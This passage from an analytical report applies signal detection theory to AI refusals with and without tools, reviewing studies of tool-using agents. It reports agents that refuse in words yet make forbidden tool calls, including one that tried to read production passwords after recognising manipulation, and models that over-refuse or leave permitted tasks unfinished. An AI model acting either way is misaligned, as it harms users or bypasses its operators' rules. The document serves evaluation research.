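Command-R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones, so H is 89% and F is 60%. By the usual formulas:

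d′ = 1.227 − 0.253 = 0.97

c = −½(1.227 + 0.253) = −0.74

Command-R had the lowest divergence of the five models largely because it seldom made tool calls. It made none on most of the benign requests either, and every call it made on a harmful request was forbidden.

*Behavior Beyond Text* also reports both call rates for all five models before any intervention in a later experiment. Command-R's rates there differ slightly from those above. d′ and c are again calculated from the published rates.

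| | No call, harmful (H) | No call, benign (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 88% | 58% | 0.97 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 61% | 0.76 | −0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 7% | 0.74 | +1.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 49% | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 34% | 0.13 | +0.35 |

Gemma and Llama have almost the same d′, but Gemma called no tool for most harmful and most harmless requests, while Llama called one for most of both. Qwen called tools about as often for harmful requests as for harmless ones.

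Llama's row is doubtful. In this experiment it made unsafe calls on 52% of harmful requests, compared with 28.9% in the main test, and the study doesn't explain the difference. At least 73% of each model's calls on harmful requests in the main test were unsafe, so Llama must have called a tool on between 28.9% and about 40% of those requests. It called one on 83% of the benign requests. These rates put its d′ between 1.2 and 1.5, which would make it the best of the five models instead of the third best.

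A missing call is often not a refusal. In the same experiment, Command-R made no call on 58% of benign requests, but a model judge found that it refused only 3%. For Qwen, the figures were 34% and 0%. The models may have answered from memory, asked for a missing patient number or described the tool without using it. A general tendency not to call tools raises both H and F, just as a stricter refusal threshold would. Command-R's c of −0.74 therefore can't be read as a measure of its caution about harm.

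A tool call doesn't always mean the model complied. About a third of Llama's calls on harmful requests broke none of the rules. Counting these as cautious responses would raise its H from 23% to 48% and its d′ from 0.74 to 1.43.

### The refusal direction

To find out why the models behave differently with tools, *Behavior Beyond Text* examined their activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The team averaged the activations just before the reply, separately for harmful and benign chat requests. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction. The further a request's activations lie along it, the stronger the refusal signal.

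The name is a little misleading, because the calculation compares harmful requests with benign ones, not refused requests with answered ones. But when the team compared refused and answered harmful requests, they got a similar direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.69 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones).

When tools were available, the signal from harmful requests weakened in four of the five models and did not change significantly in the fifth, Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. This AUC measures how well an outside observer could predict the model's calls, not how well the model separates harmful from benign requests.

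To test whether the signal causes tool calls or only predicts them, the team gave the models harmful requests with tools available but reset the signal to its level in the matching chat request.

| | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
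| Command-R | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

About two-thirds or more of the unsafe calls remained in every model except Gemma. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. The results for Gemma and Command-R are less certain because each had initially made fewer than 40 unsafe calls.

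A stricter threshold would produce fewer calls, but this test included no benign requests. In a steering experiment, the team added different amounts of the refusal direction to the activations while the models answered both harmful and benign requests. The next table omits steering strengths at which at least a quarter of the output was garbled, and it again counts a missing call as the cautious response.

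| | Steering | No call, harmful (H) | No call, benign (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 23% | 7% | 0.74 | +1.11 |
| | Weak | 51% | 29% | 0.58 | +0.26 |
| | Strong | 97% | 88% | 0.71 | −1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 39% | 34% | 0.13 | +0.35 |
| | Weak | 52% | 37% | 0.38 | +0.14 |
| | Strong | 68% | 52% | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 61% | 49% | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| | Weak | 69% | 48% | 0.55 | −0.22 |
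| | Strong | 98% | 95% | 0.41 | −1.85 |
| Command-R | None | 88% | 58% | 0.97 | −0.69 |
| | Weak | 96% | 60% | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 85% | 61% | 0.76 | −0.66 |
| | Weak | 96% | 93% | 0.27 | −1.61 |

Llama's results are close to a pure threshold shift, since its criterion moved by more than 2.6 while its d′ stayed between 0.58 and 0.74 across the three settings. Gemma lost most of its modest ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Weak steering may have helped Mistral and Command-R, which made fewer calls on harmful requests and about as many on benign ones. If the experiment used 200 requests of each kind, as a related one did, each d′ would have a margin of error of about ±0.25 to ±0.5, so most of the smaller differences could be chance.

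No steering strength removed nearly all the unsafe tool calls without serious damage. In Mistral and Llama, steering strong enough to remove them also removed about 90% of the benign calls. In Qwen, it garbled half of the output.

So part of the effect behaves like a threshold shift. Tools weaken a signal, the refusal direction, that makes the models hold back, and strengthening it again makes them hold back from harmless work too. But the refusal direction leaves much unexplained. Llama's signal did not weaken with tools, yet Llama still made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, though they should have refused fewer if it controlled their refusals. The reset also covered only one direction at one layer, and refusal may depend on several.

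*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found a higher refusal threshold with tools, which is stronger evidence of such a shift. Its figures also suggest a small loss of information about harm. The best readout of harm from the activations had an average AUC of 0.92 in chat and 0.88 with tools (calculated from the published values), and the AUC fell in every model. On the equal-width assumption, d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.6. These values measure how much a simple method can read from the activations, and the model may use more or less of that information.

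### Evidence from larger models

*Behavior Beyond Text* tests models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Its design builds on *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested six much more capable models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those six models received requests for forbidden data in six regulated fields, and most of the requests used known tricks for getting around refusals.

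*Mind the GAP* counts the runs in which a model makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its final reply. It does not include a chat version without tools. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. For Claude, the share was 7%. Even with a prompt that stressed safety, the six models produced 219 such runs.

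Some of these runs don't show a model contradicting itself. A model might query a database, see that the results are confidential and then decline to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the query is already a violation, because in a real system the query would have reached the data.

Their results also show how much of an agent's apparent safety can come from not using tools. The table gives results for three of the models under the neutral and safety prompts.

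| | Prompt | No forbidden call | No call at all | Safe runs among those with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Neutral | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| | Safety | 95% | 93% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | Neutral | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| | Safety | 73% | 67% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Neutral | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| | Safety | 38% | 23% | 19% |

The safety prompt produced a 42-percentage-point increase in the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls. The increase in runs with no tool calls would alone have produced a gain of about 40 points. This resembles the result of restoring the refusal signal in the smaller models. Even the prompt that encouraged tool use raised DeepSeek's share of safe runs, from 21% to 50%, because DeepSeek used its tools less with that prompt, for unknown reasons.

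These rates aren't enough to calculate d′. *Mind the GAP* includes legitimate requests, and the models made forbidden calls in 3.8% of those runs. But it doesn't report how often the models declined permitted work, the rate needed for F.

Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they recognized the danger but did not act on that judgment. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it, then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the tool's own access controls would determine whether it could. A crude keyword count put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in this category.

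Claude's reliance on access controls would be reasonable if they existed. When Cartagena and Teixeira turned on software that blocked forbidden calls, the share of answers containing personal data fell, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. This scaffold made the system safer, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The test could have missed a change in attempts of up to about 10 points.

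Two other studies include frontier models. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compared 1,040 pairs of harmful prompts, with and without tool framing. With tool framing, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate fell from 80.7% to 69.9%, DeepSeek-Chat's from 76.9% to 46.3%, and that of GPT-OSS-20b, a smaller open model, from 85.2% to 45.0%. Because the study used only harmful prompts, the drops could reflect either a shift in the refusal threshold or worse judgment.

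Nawal and colleagues published how often three closed models fetched a given web page in their test, both when the task was harmful and when it was to write a summary. The last two columns are calculated from these call rates.

| | Page not fetched, harmful (H) | Page not fetched, summary (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 5.4% | 2.40 | +0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 1.4% | 2.35 | +1.02 |
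| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8% | 6.8% | 1.79 | +0.60 |

All three models have a much higher d′ than those in *Behavior Beyond Text*, but a plain summary is an unusually easy benign task. Their criteria are all positive, so they lean toward making the call.

Today's leading agents may not share Qwen3-14B's faults, and the newest models may err in the other direction. GPT-5.5 seemed to do so in Yang and colleagues' test, where it left unfinished most of the tasks that looked risky but were permitted.

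### One request, two responses

An agent that refuses a request in words and then acts on it anyway may have different refusal thresholds for text and for actions. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, call this mismatch between words and actions "cognitive-action decoupling". They found it in several models and report that agents can keep proposing unsafe actions after a refusal, even when the software blocks those actions.

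In a related experiment, reported in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, the same team (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) told Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B that no single transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a payment was also forbidden, then asked for larger transfers. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with a transfer tool it broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral kept to the rules on plain requests but broke them in 76% of the reworded ones.

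In requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs when software blocked them, and completed them in 41% when the software allowed them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. But the two figures come from different runs, and nothing was blocked in the second set, so blocking can't explain the gap. Yu, Carroll and Bentley also report no results for transfers within the limit, so we can't tell whether the agent had lost track of the rules or had become more willing to transfer money in general.

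If words and actions have separate thresholds, a single d′ can't describe both. The five models in *Behavior Beyond Text* refused 44% to 76% of harmful chat requests and at most about 1% of benign ones. Their d′ was therefore roughly 2.7 to 3.6 for refusing in words, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 for withholding a tool call. The response being measured changed along with the set-up, so this gap doesn't show that tools impaired the models' judgment. The benign chat prompts were also easy, such as a question about public guidelines for treating asthma.

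The simple theory could still hold if a single scale of apparent harm had two cut-offs. A model might refuse in words above one level and stop calling tools only above a higher one. Requests between the two levels would get both a refusal and a tool call, as in the Gemma example. But no request could get the reverse, a harmful answer without a tool call.

Nawal and colleagues gave 296 harmful requests to Granite-3.1-8B, one of the open models they tested. It fetched the page while refusing in words about 36 times, and gave a harmful answer without fetching the page about 36 times (calculated from the published rates). A general reluctance to use the tool can't explain the second group, because Granite fetched every page it had to summarize. A single score for each request, with one cut-off for words and another for actions, therefore can't explain both groups. Granite seems to have scored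 requests differently when choosing its words and when choosing its actions.

The two scores are probably related. Across all seven open models, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues also trained each model on 80 written refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. After this training, three models fetched pages for 20, 55 and 62 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests, and still fetched about 95% or more of the pages to be summarized. If these models started from the rates in the main experiment, d′ rose from about 1.7 to more than 2.1 in Hermes 3 and Mistral-Nemo but did not rise in Llama-3.1-8B. So training a model on written responses without tools can improve its choice of tool calls.

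It did not do so reliably. Two of the other four models stopped fetching pages even for summaries, one fetched noticeably fewer, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The objection limits what signal detection theory can compare, but doesn't rule out using it. A tester can calculate one d′ for words and another for tool calls, and compare each across tool-using scaffolds. Comparing a model called directly, without tools, with an agent that has them is harder, because the model without tools has no tool calls to count. That comparison needs an outcome that exists in both set-ups, such as whether the user gets the requested help, through words or actions.

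Nawal and colleagues measured this outcome for the harmful requests. Mistral-7B seldom fetched a page but often answered from memory. It looks the safest of their seven open models if we count only harmful answers that follow a tool call, but it is the third worst if we count all harmful answers.

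## Models predicting their own refusals, and how to draw an ROC curve

Models that refuse in words and act anyway might also be poor at predicting what they will do. Gondil tested whether four models could predict their own refusals in plain chat, without scaffolds. Gondil asked the models how confident they were, and someone testing a scaffold can use answers like these to draw an ROC curve for a system that otherwise only refuses or complies.

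### Predicting a refusal and judging harm

Gondil put together 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. The models first predicted whether they would refuse a request, and rated their confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. They then received the same request in a fresh conversation. This produced 3,754 predictions with matching responses.

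| | Correct predictions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

In this table, a hit is a refusal the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. Llama's d′ is slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, but its accuracy is 16 points lower because it predicted far too many refusals.

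The "signal" in these values of d′ is the model's own later refusal, not the harmfulness of the request, so d′ measures how well the model predicts its refusals rather than how well it judges safety. A model that refused every question about gardening and nothing else would get a high d′ if it predicted those refusals accurately, and d′ would be near zero for a model that refused exactly the harmful requests but could not predict that it would.

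Sensitivity was much lower for requests that a model refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 for requests it nearly always answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered. Gondil attributes the drop to real uncertainty in the model's decision. Most requests had only three wordings, so if a model refused one, predicting "comply" for all three would be right 67% of the time. To do better, the model must predict which wording it will refuse, which is a very hard test of self-knowledge. GPT-5.2 was right 66% and 69% of the time in the two borderline groups, and the Claude models were right 75% to 79% of the time.

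Three versions of a request can't produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, which also explains why almost no request had one. Gondil instead takes this as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing.

The study used the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1. Llama's published d′, c and accuracy are almost exactly what they would be if it had refused 81 of its 1,070 requests and predicted all 81 refusals. This reconstruction may be wrong, because Llama's accuracy within separate groups of requests points to more refusals. If it is right, the correction changed a hit rate of 100% to 81.5/82, or 99.4%. When a system makes no errors on one set of items, the corrected d′ depends partly on the size of that set. Had Llama refused 1,000 requests and predicted them all, with the same false-alarm rate, its d′ would have been 4.07 instead of 3.29.

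### Four ways to get more than one point

Drawing a curve means moving the threshold while leaving sensitivity alone, and each of the available methods can change something else as well.

Confidence ratings need the fewest resources of any method. The tester uses each yes-or-no prediction and its confidence rating to place it on a scale from "certain to refuse" to "certain to answer", and treats each step as a possible cut-off. But the rating is a separate response from the refusal, and asking for it changes the prompt. An agent that gives its rating before it starts work also can't account for what it will later retrieve.

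Some models' confidence ratings carry little information about whether their predictions are correct. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 87% of its predictions. It was right in 90% of those cases and in 83% of the rest (calculated from the published rates). Llama was right 76% of the time when fully confident and 94% of the time when less sure, so higher confidence may correspond to lower accuracy on parts of its scale.

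The harmfulness ratings would be more useful for studying judgment. Comparing them with the assigned harm levels would give an ROC curve for the model's ratings, and comparing them with its refusals would show how often it answers requests it has rated harmful. Gondil used the ratings mainly to explain prediction errors.

With repeated sampling, the tester runs each request several times, for example ten, and scores it by the number of refusals. This works only if the responses vary. For 87% to 89% of the requests, the Claude models behaved consistently across versions of the request, so most scores would probably be 0 or 10 and the curve would have few useful points.

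Combining ten runs also removes some of the chance variation between runs. If this variation made up a quarter of the variance in each bell curve, removing all of it would raise d′ from 1.81 to 2.09. Both set-ups in a comparison therefore need the same number of runs, which is expensive for agents. An ROC curve from ten combined runs also describes a vote among them, while a user gets only one run.

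A tester can also vary the strictness of the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth plotted an operating point for each kind of prompt, but they drew their ROC curves from each model's average d′ and caution that these are not real threshold sweeps. Their prompts also changed more than strictness. Average d′ was 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of clarifying questions, which count as non-refusals, from 32% to 47%.

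A better series would repeat one prompt and vary only how much doubt it says should lead to a refusal, but it might still cover little of the curve. At a d′ of 2.4, the gap between Gupta and Tanwisuth's strictest and most lenient kinds of prompt is equivalent to F ranging from 4% to 7% and H from 74% to 82%. In an agent, the scaffold's own instructions could further weaken the effect of the prompt's wording.

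Steering a model's activations allows finer control but requires access to its weights. It can also damage the model, as it did in some of the experiments where Dong and colleagues steered five models toward calling tools. The criterion for calling a tool moved from +0.39 to −0.13 in Mistral-24B but only from −0.30 to −0.33 in phi-4. Phi-4's accuracy still fell by 3.8 points, far more than such a small shift could cause.

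Zhang and colleagues measured how a blank image changed one model's activations. When they added that change to the model's activations on requests without an image, it refused 21 more requests per 100. As a useful control, they also added a random direction of the same size, which had no such effect.

The tester can instead leave the threshold alone and vary the requests. Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They used a rule to score each question from −3 to +3 for how much the tool would help. The slope of a model's "yes" rate against this score is its sensitivity, and the score at which the rate crosses 50% is its criterion.

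The models mostly responded to whether the tool helped, not how much. No model said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Refusals may behave similarly, since the refusal rate in Gondil's study jumped from 0.3% at the third harm level to 57% at the fourth. A tester can roughly locate the threshold from such a jump, but would need many requests between those two levels to measure the slope well.

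### A curve from ratings

Suppose a scaffolded model rates 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. The counts below are invented.

| Rating | Harmful requests | Benign requests | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to refuse | 50 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.05 |
| Probably refuse | 13 | 5 | 63% | 7% | 1.81 |
| Unsure | 12 | 9 | 75% | 16% | 1.67 |
| Probably answer | 9 | 15 | 84% | 31% | 1.49 |
| Certain to answer | 16 | 69 | 100% | 100% | – |

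H and F are running totals. In the top row, a request counts as refused only if the model predicted it would certainly refuse. The next row also includes "probably refuse", so H rises from 50% to 63% and F from 2% to 7%. Plotting H against F and joining the points with straight lines from the origin gives an AUC of 0.85. A smooth curve through the points lies slightly above those lines and has an AUC of 0.87.

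All the rows describe the same model and the same ratings, yet d′ falls from 2.05 to 1.49. This happens because the formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, while the harmful curve behind these counts is 1.5 times as wide as the benign one. A tester who had only the top row for the direct call and only the fourth row for the scaffold would report that the scaffold lowered d′ by 0.56, although only the threshold had moved.

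Several points on the ROC curve are enough to show that the benign and harmful curves have different widths. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the width of the benign curve divided by the width of the harmful one. Equal widths would give a slope of 1, but here the slope between the first and fourth rows is 0.64, close to the true value of 0.67.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with reasoning turned on, adding a blank image cut GLM-4.6V-Flash's refusals of harmless requests from 12.9% to 2.4% and of harmful ones from 77.1% to 60.7%. Its calculated d′ rose from 1.87 to 2.25. That rise would reflect better judgment if the benign and harmful curves were equally wide, but if the harmful curve is 1.8 times as wide as the benign one, the image moved only the threshold.

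The same doubt applies to the research agents' gains in *SciHazard*. If the harmful curve were about twice as wide as the benign one, that would explain o3-mini's higher d′ inside DeerFlow without any change in judgment. To explain DeepSeek-R1's gain the same way, the harmful curve would have to be about 3.4 times as wide, which is harder to believe.

### Comparing two curves

With a curve for each set-up, a tester can compare AUCs or hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. The next table shows both comparisons for two invented systems. The direct call comes from the first worked example, with a d′ of 1.81 and equally wide bell curves. The scaffold has the smooth curve behind the ratings above.

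| | AUC | H when F is 2% | H when F is 5% | H when F is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 0.90 | 40% | 57% | 90% |
| Scaffold | 0.87 | 49% | 59% | 84% |

The direct call has the higher AUC, but the scaffold refuses more harmful requests when F is low. The curves cross at an F of about 8%, so the scaffold is better for a developer who will accept needless refusals on only 2% of benign requests, and the direct call is better for one who will accept 30%. The scaffold has changed how the system separates harmful requests from benign ones.

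AUC gives weight to every threshold, including many that no developer would choose. Comparing H at a fixed F avoids this, but the tester should choose that F before seeing the results, since a later choice could favor either system. The measured F is also uncertain. With 375 benign requests, a rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points.

One point per system is enough if the scaffold has both a higher H and a lower F than the direct call. A threshold shift can't produce that, whatever the widths of the bell curves, though sampling error could.

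### The best threshold

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among harmful requests than among benign ones. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a system should refuse when this ratio is greater than

(benign share / harmful share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 1% of requests are harmful and a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the result is 99 × 1/50, or 1.98, so the system should refuse a request if its score is at least about twice as common among harmful requests as among benign ones. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad, the result is 0.099, and the system should refuse even when the score is ten times as common among benign requests. If the two sets of scores form equally wide bell curves, the best criterion is again the natural logarithm of this result, divided by d′.

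The next table applies this to the direct call and scaffold A from the first worked example, which have nearly the same d′. It gives the weighted total of errors per 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, counting each needless refusal as 1.

| Cost of a harmful answer | Direct call (c = −0.38) | Scaffold A (c = +0.06) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,470 | 2,683 | 2,484 (c = +0.38) |
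| 1,000 | 12,970 | 21,683 | 7,841 (c = −1.28) |

Scaffold A gives ten more harmful answers than the direct call and 1,287 fewer needless refusals. It is the better system if a harmful answer is less than about 129 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the worse one otherwise. A threshold shift can therefore improve or reduce safety even though the system's judgment is the same. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold would refuse 65% of benign requests, so the developer needs a higher d′ more than a better threshold.

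Developers already adjust thresholds for particular users and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that lets the company make the model's refusal boundary more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If 20% of a flagged user's requests are harmful instead of 1%, the ratio of benign to harmful requests falls from 99 to 4. At a d′ of 1.81, the best criterion under the formula then falls by 1.77, which means the model should refuse more readily.

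Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Anthropic is accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer jailbreaks.

### How many requests a test needs

The standard error of d′ depends on the number of harmful requests (n₁), the number of benign requests (n₂) and the two refusal rates:

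SE² = H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. It is small in the tails, so the estimate of d′ is less certain when refusal rates are near 0 or 1.

Gringras's refusal test has 125 harmful and 375 benign requests. If a system refuses 92% of the harmful requests and 15% of the benign ones in a test of that size, the standard error of d′ is 0.18. For the difference in d′ between two independent runs, the standard error is about 0.26, which is larger than a real difference of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need to reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.07. That takes thirteen times as many requests, or roughly 1,600 harmful and 4,800 benign ones. The factor depends on the operating point, and would be about eleven for rates of 90% and 30% and fifteen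 for Llama 4's estimated rates in the direct call.

Using equal numbers of harmful and benign requests would reduce the total needed from 6,400 to about 4,400, or 2,200 of each.

Sending the same requests through both set-ups can help much more. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and the mix will differ by chance between two independent samples. When both set-ups receive the same requests, most of that variation cancels out. If the two estimates have equal standard errors and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference falls by 60%, so about five times the original number of requests is enough instead of thirteen times.

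Zhang and colleagues paired each request's two answers, with and without the blank image, when they calculated the margin of error. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, the threshold shift was 0.13 with a margin of about ±0.05, compared with the roughly ±0.11 that treating the two runs as independent would have given. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning on, the image changed far more of the answers, and pairing reduced the margin only from about ±0.11 to ±0.10.

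Running the same request many times does not make up for having few requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth give d′ values of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. They tried many prompts on each model, but the set shared by all their models had only 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests. In a single pass through those 28, a perfect score would give a corrected d′ of 3.57, and answering one unsafe request would lower it to 2.95. The ranking of the three models could easily change with another set of requests.

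### What a report on a scaffold should contain

For the direct call and for each scaffold, a report should include:

- the number of harmful and benign requests and how many of each the system refused;
- how many requests in each set changed from refused to answered, and how many changed the other way;
- the same counts for a second run of the direct call, to show how much changes by chance;
- separate counts of partial refusals, clarifying questions, failed attempts and requests blocked by a provider's filter;
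- results at two or more thresholds, or a statement that d′ rests on the assumption of equally wide bell curves;
- a check of the refusal labels by a second judge and by people.

Zhang and colleagues come close to this standard in their blank-image study. They publish both refusal rates for all 22 settings (17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off) and analyze how many requests changed in each direction. They also repeated two conditions in 15 settings. The estimated threshold shift changed by 0.05 or less in 14 of them and by 0.08 in the other, even though random sampling was off.

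Checking the labels is important. Zhang and colleagues' two model judges agreed on whether the model had refused in 95.3% of 85,927 answers. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, which used six categories, a human rater agreed with the automated label on only 72 of 105 responses. Most disagreements involved offers of safer help.

Developers' own safety reports, called system cards, now often cover both kinds of error in chat. OpenAI plots how safely GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and finds that it does better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A threshold shift alone could not improve both. For agents, however, the card's section on safe completions covers only how safely the model acts in sensitive or unsafe scenarios. It gives no matching rate for legitimate tasks, so a model could also score higher by becoming more reluctant to act.

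Anthropic also reports both kinds of error for agents. In Claude Code and computer-use tests, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more benign ones. Both results look like differences in refusal threshold, although judgment may differ as well.

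These comparisons are between models, so they don't show how Claude Code affects any one model. The chat and agent results also appear in separate chapters, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic has kept this arrangement in its November card.

Published chat rates are sometimes enough to calculate d′, but they can hide differences between topics. *Section 8*, an online summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate of 0.06%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates are 99.27% and 0.71%. If every harmless response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, Mythos Preview has a d′ of 5.3 and a c of +0.61, and Opus 4.6 has a d′ of 4.9 and a c of 0.00. Mythos Preview therefore seems more lenient and slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But nearly all of its extra harmful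 answers concerned illegal and controlled substances. On that topic it failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6, so a single threshold for all topics describes the results badly.

OpenAI's safety tests on harmful chat requests and Anthropic's agent tests both left out the safeguards that surround the model in each company's products, so the published rates don't describe the systems people use. Anthropic could measure part of the difference with models it already offers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Sending the same harmful and benign requests to both would show whether those safeguards only increase refusals or also better separate harmful requests from benign ones.
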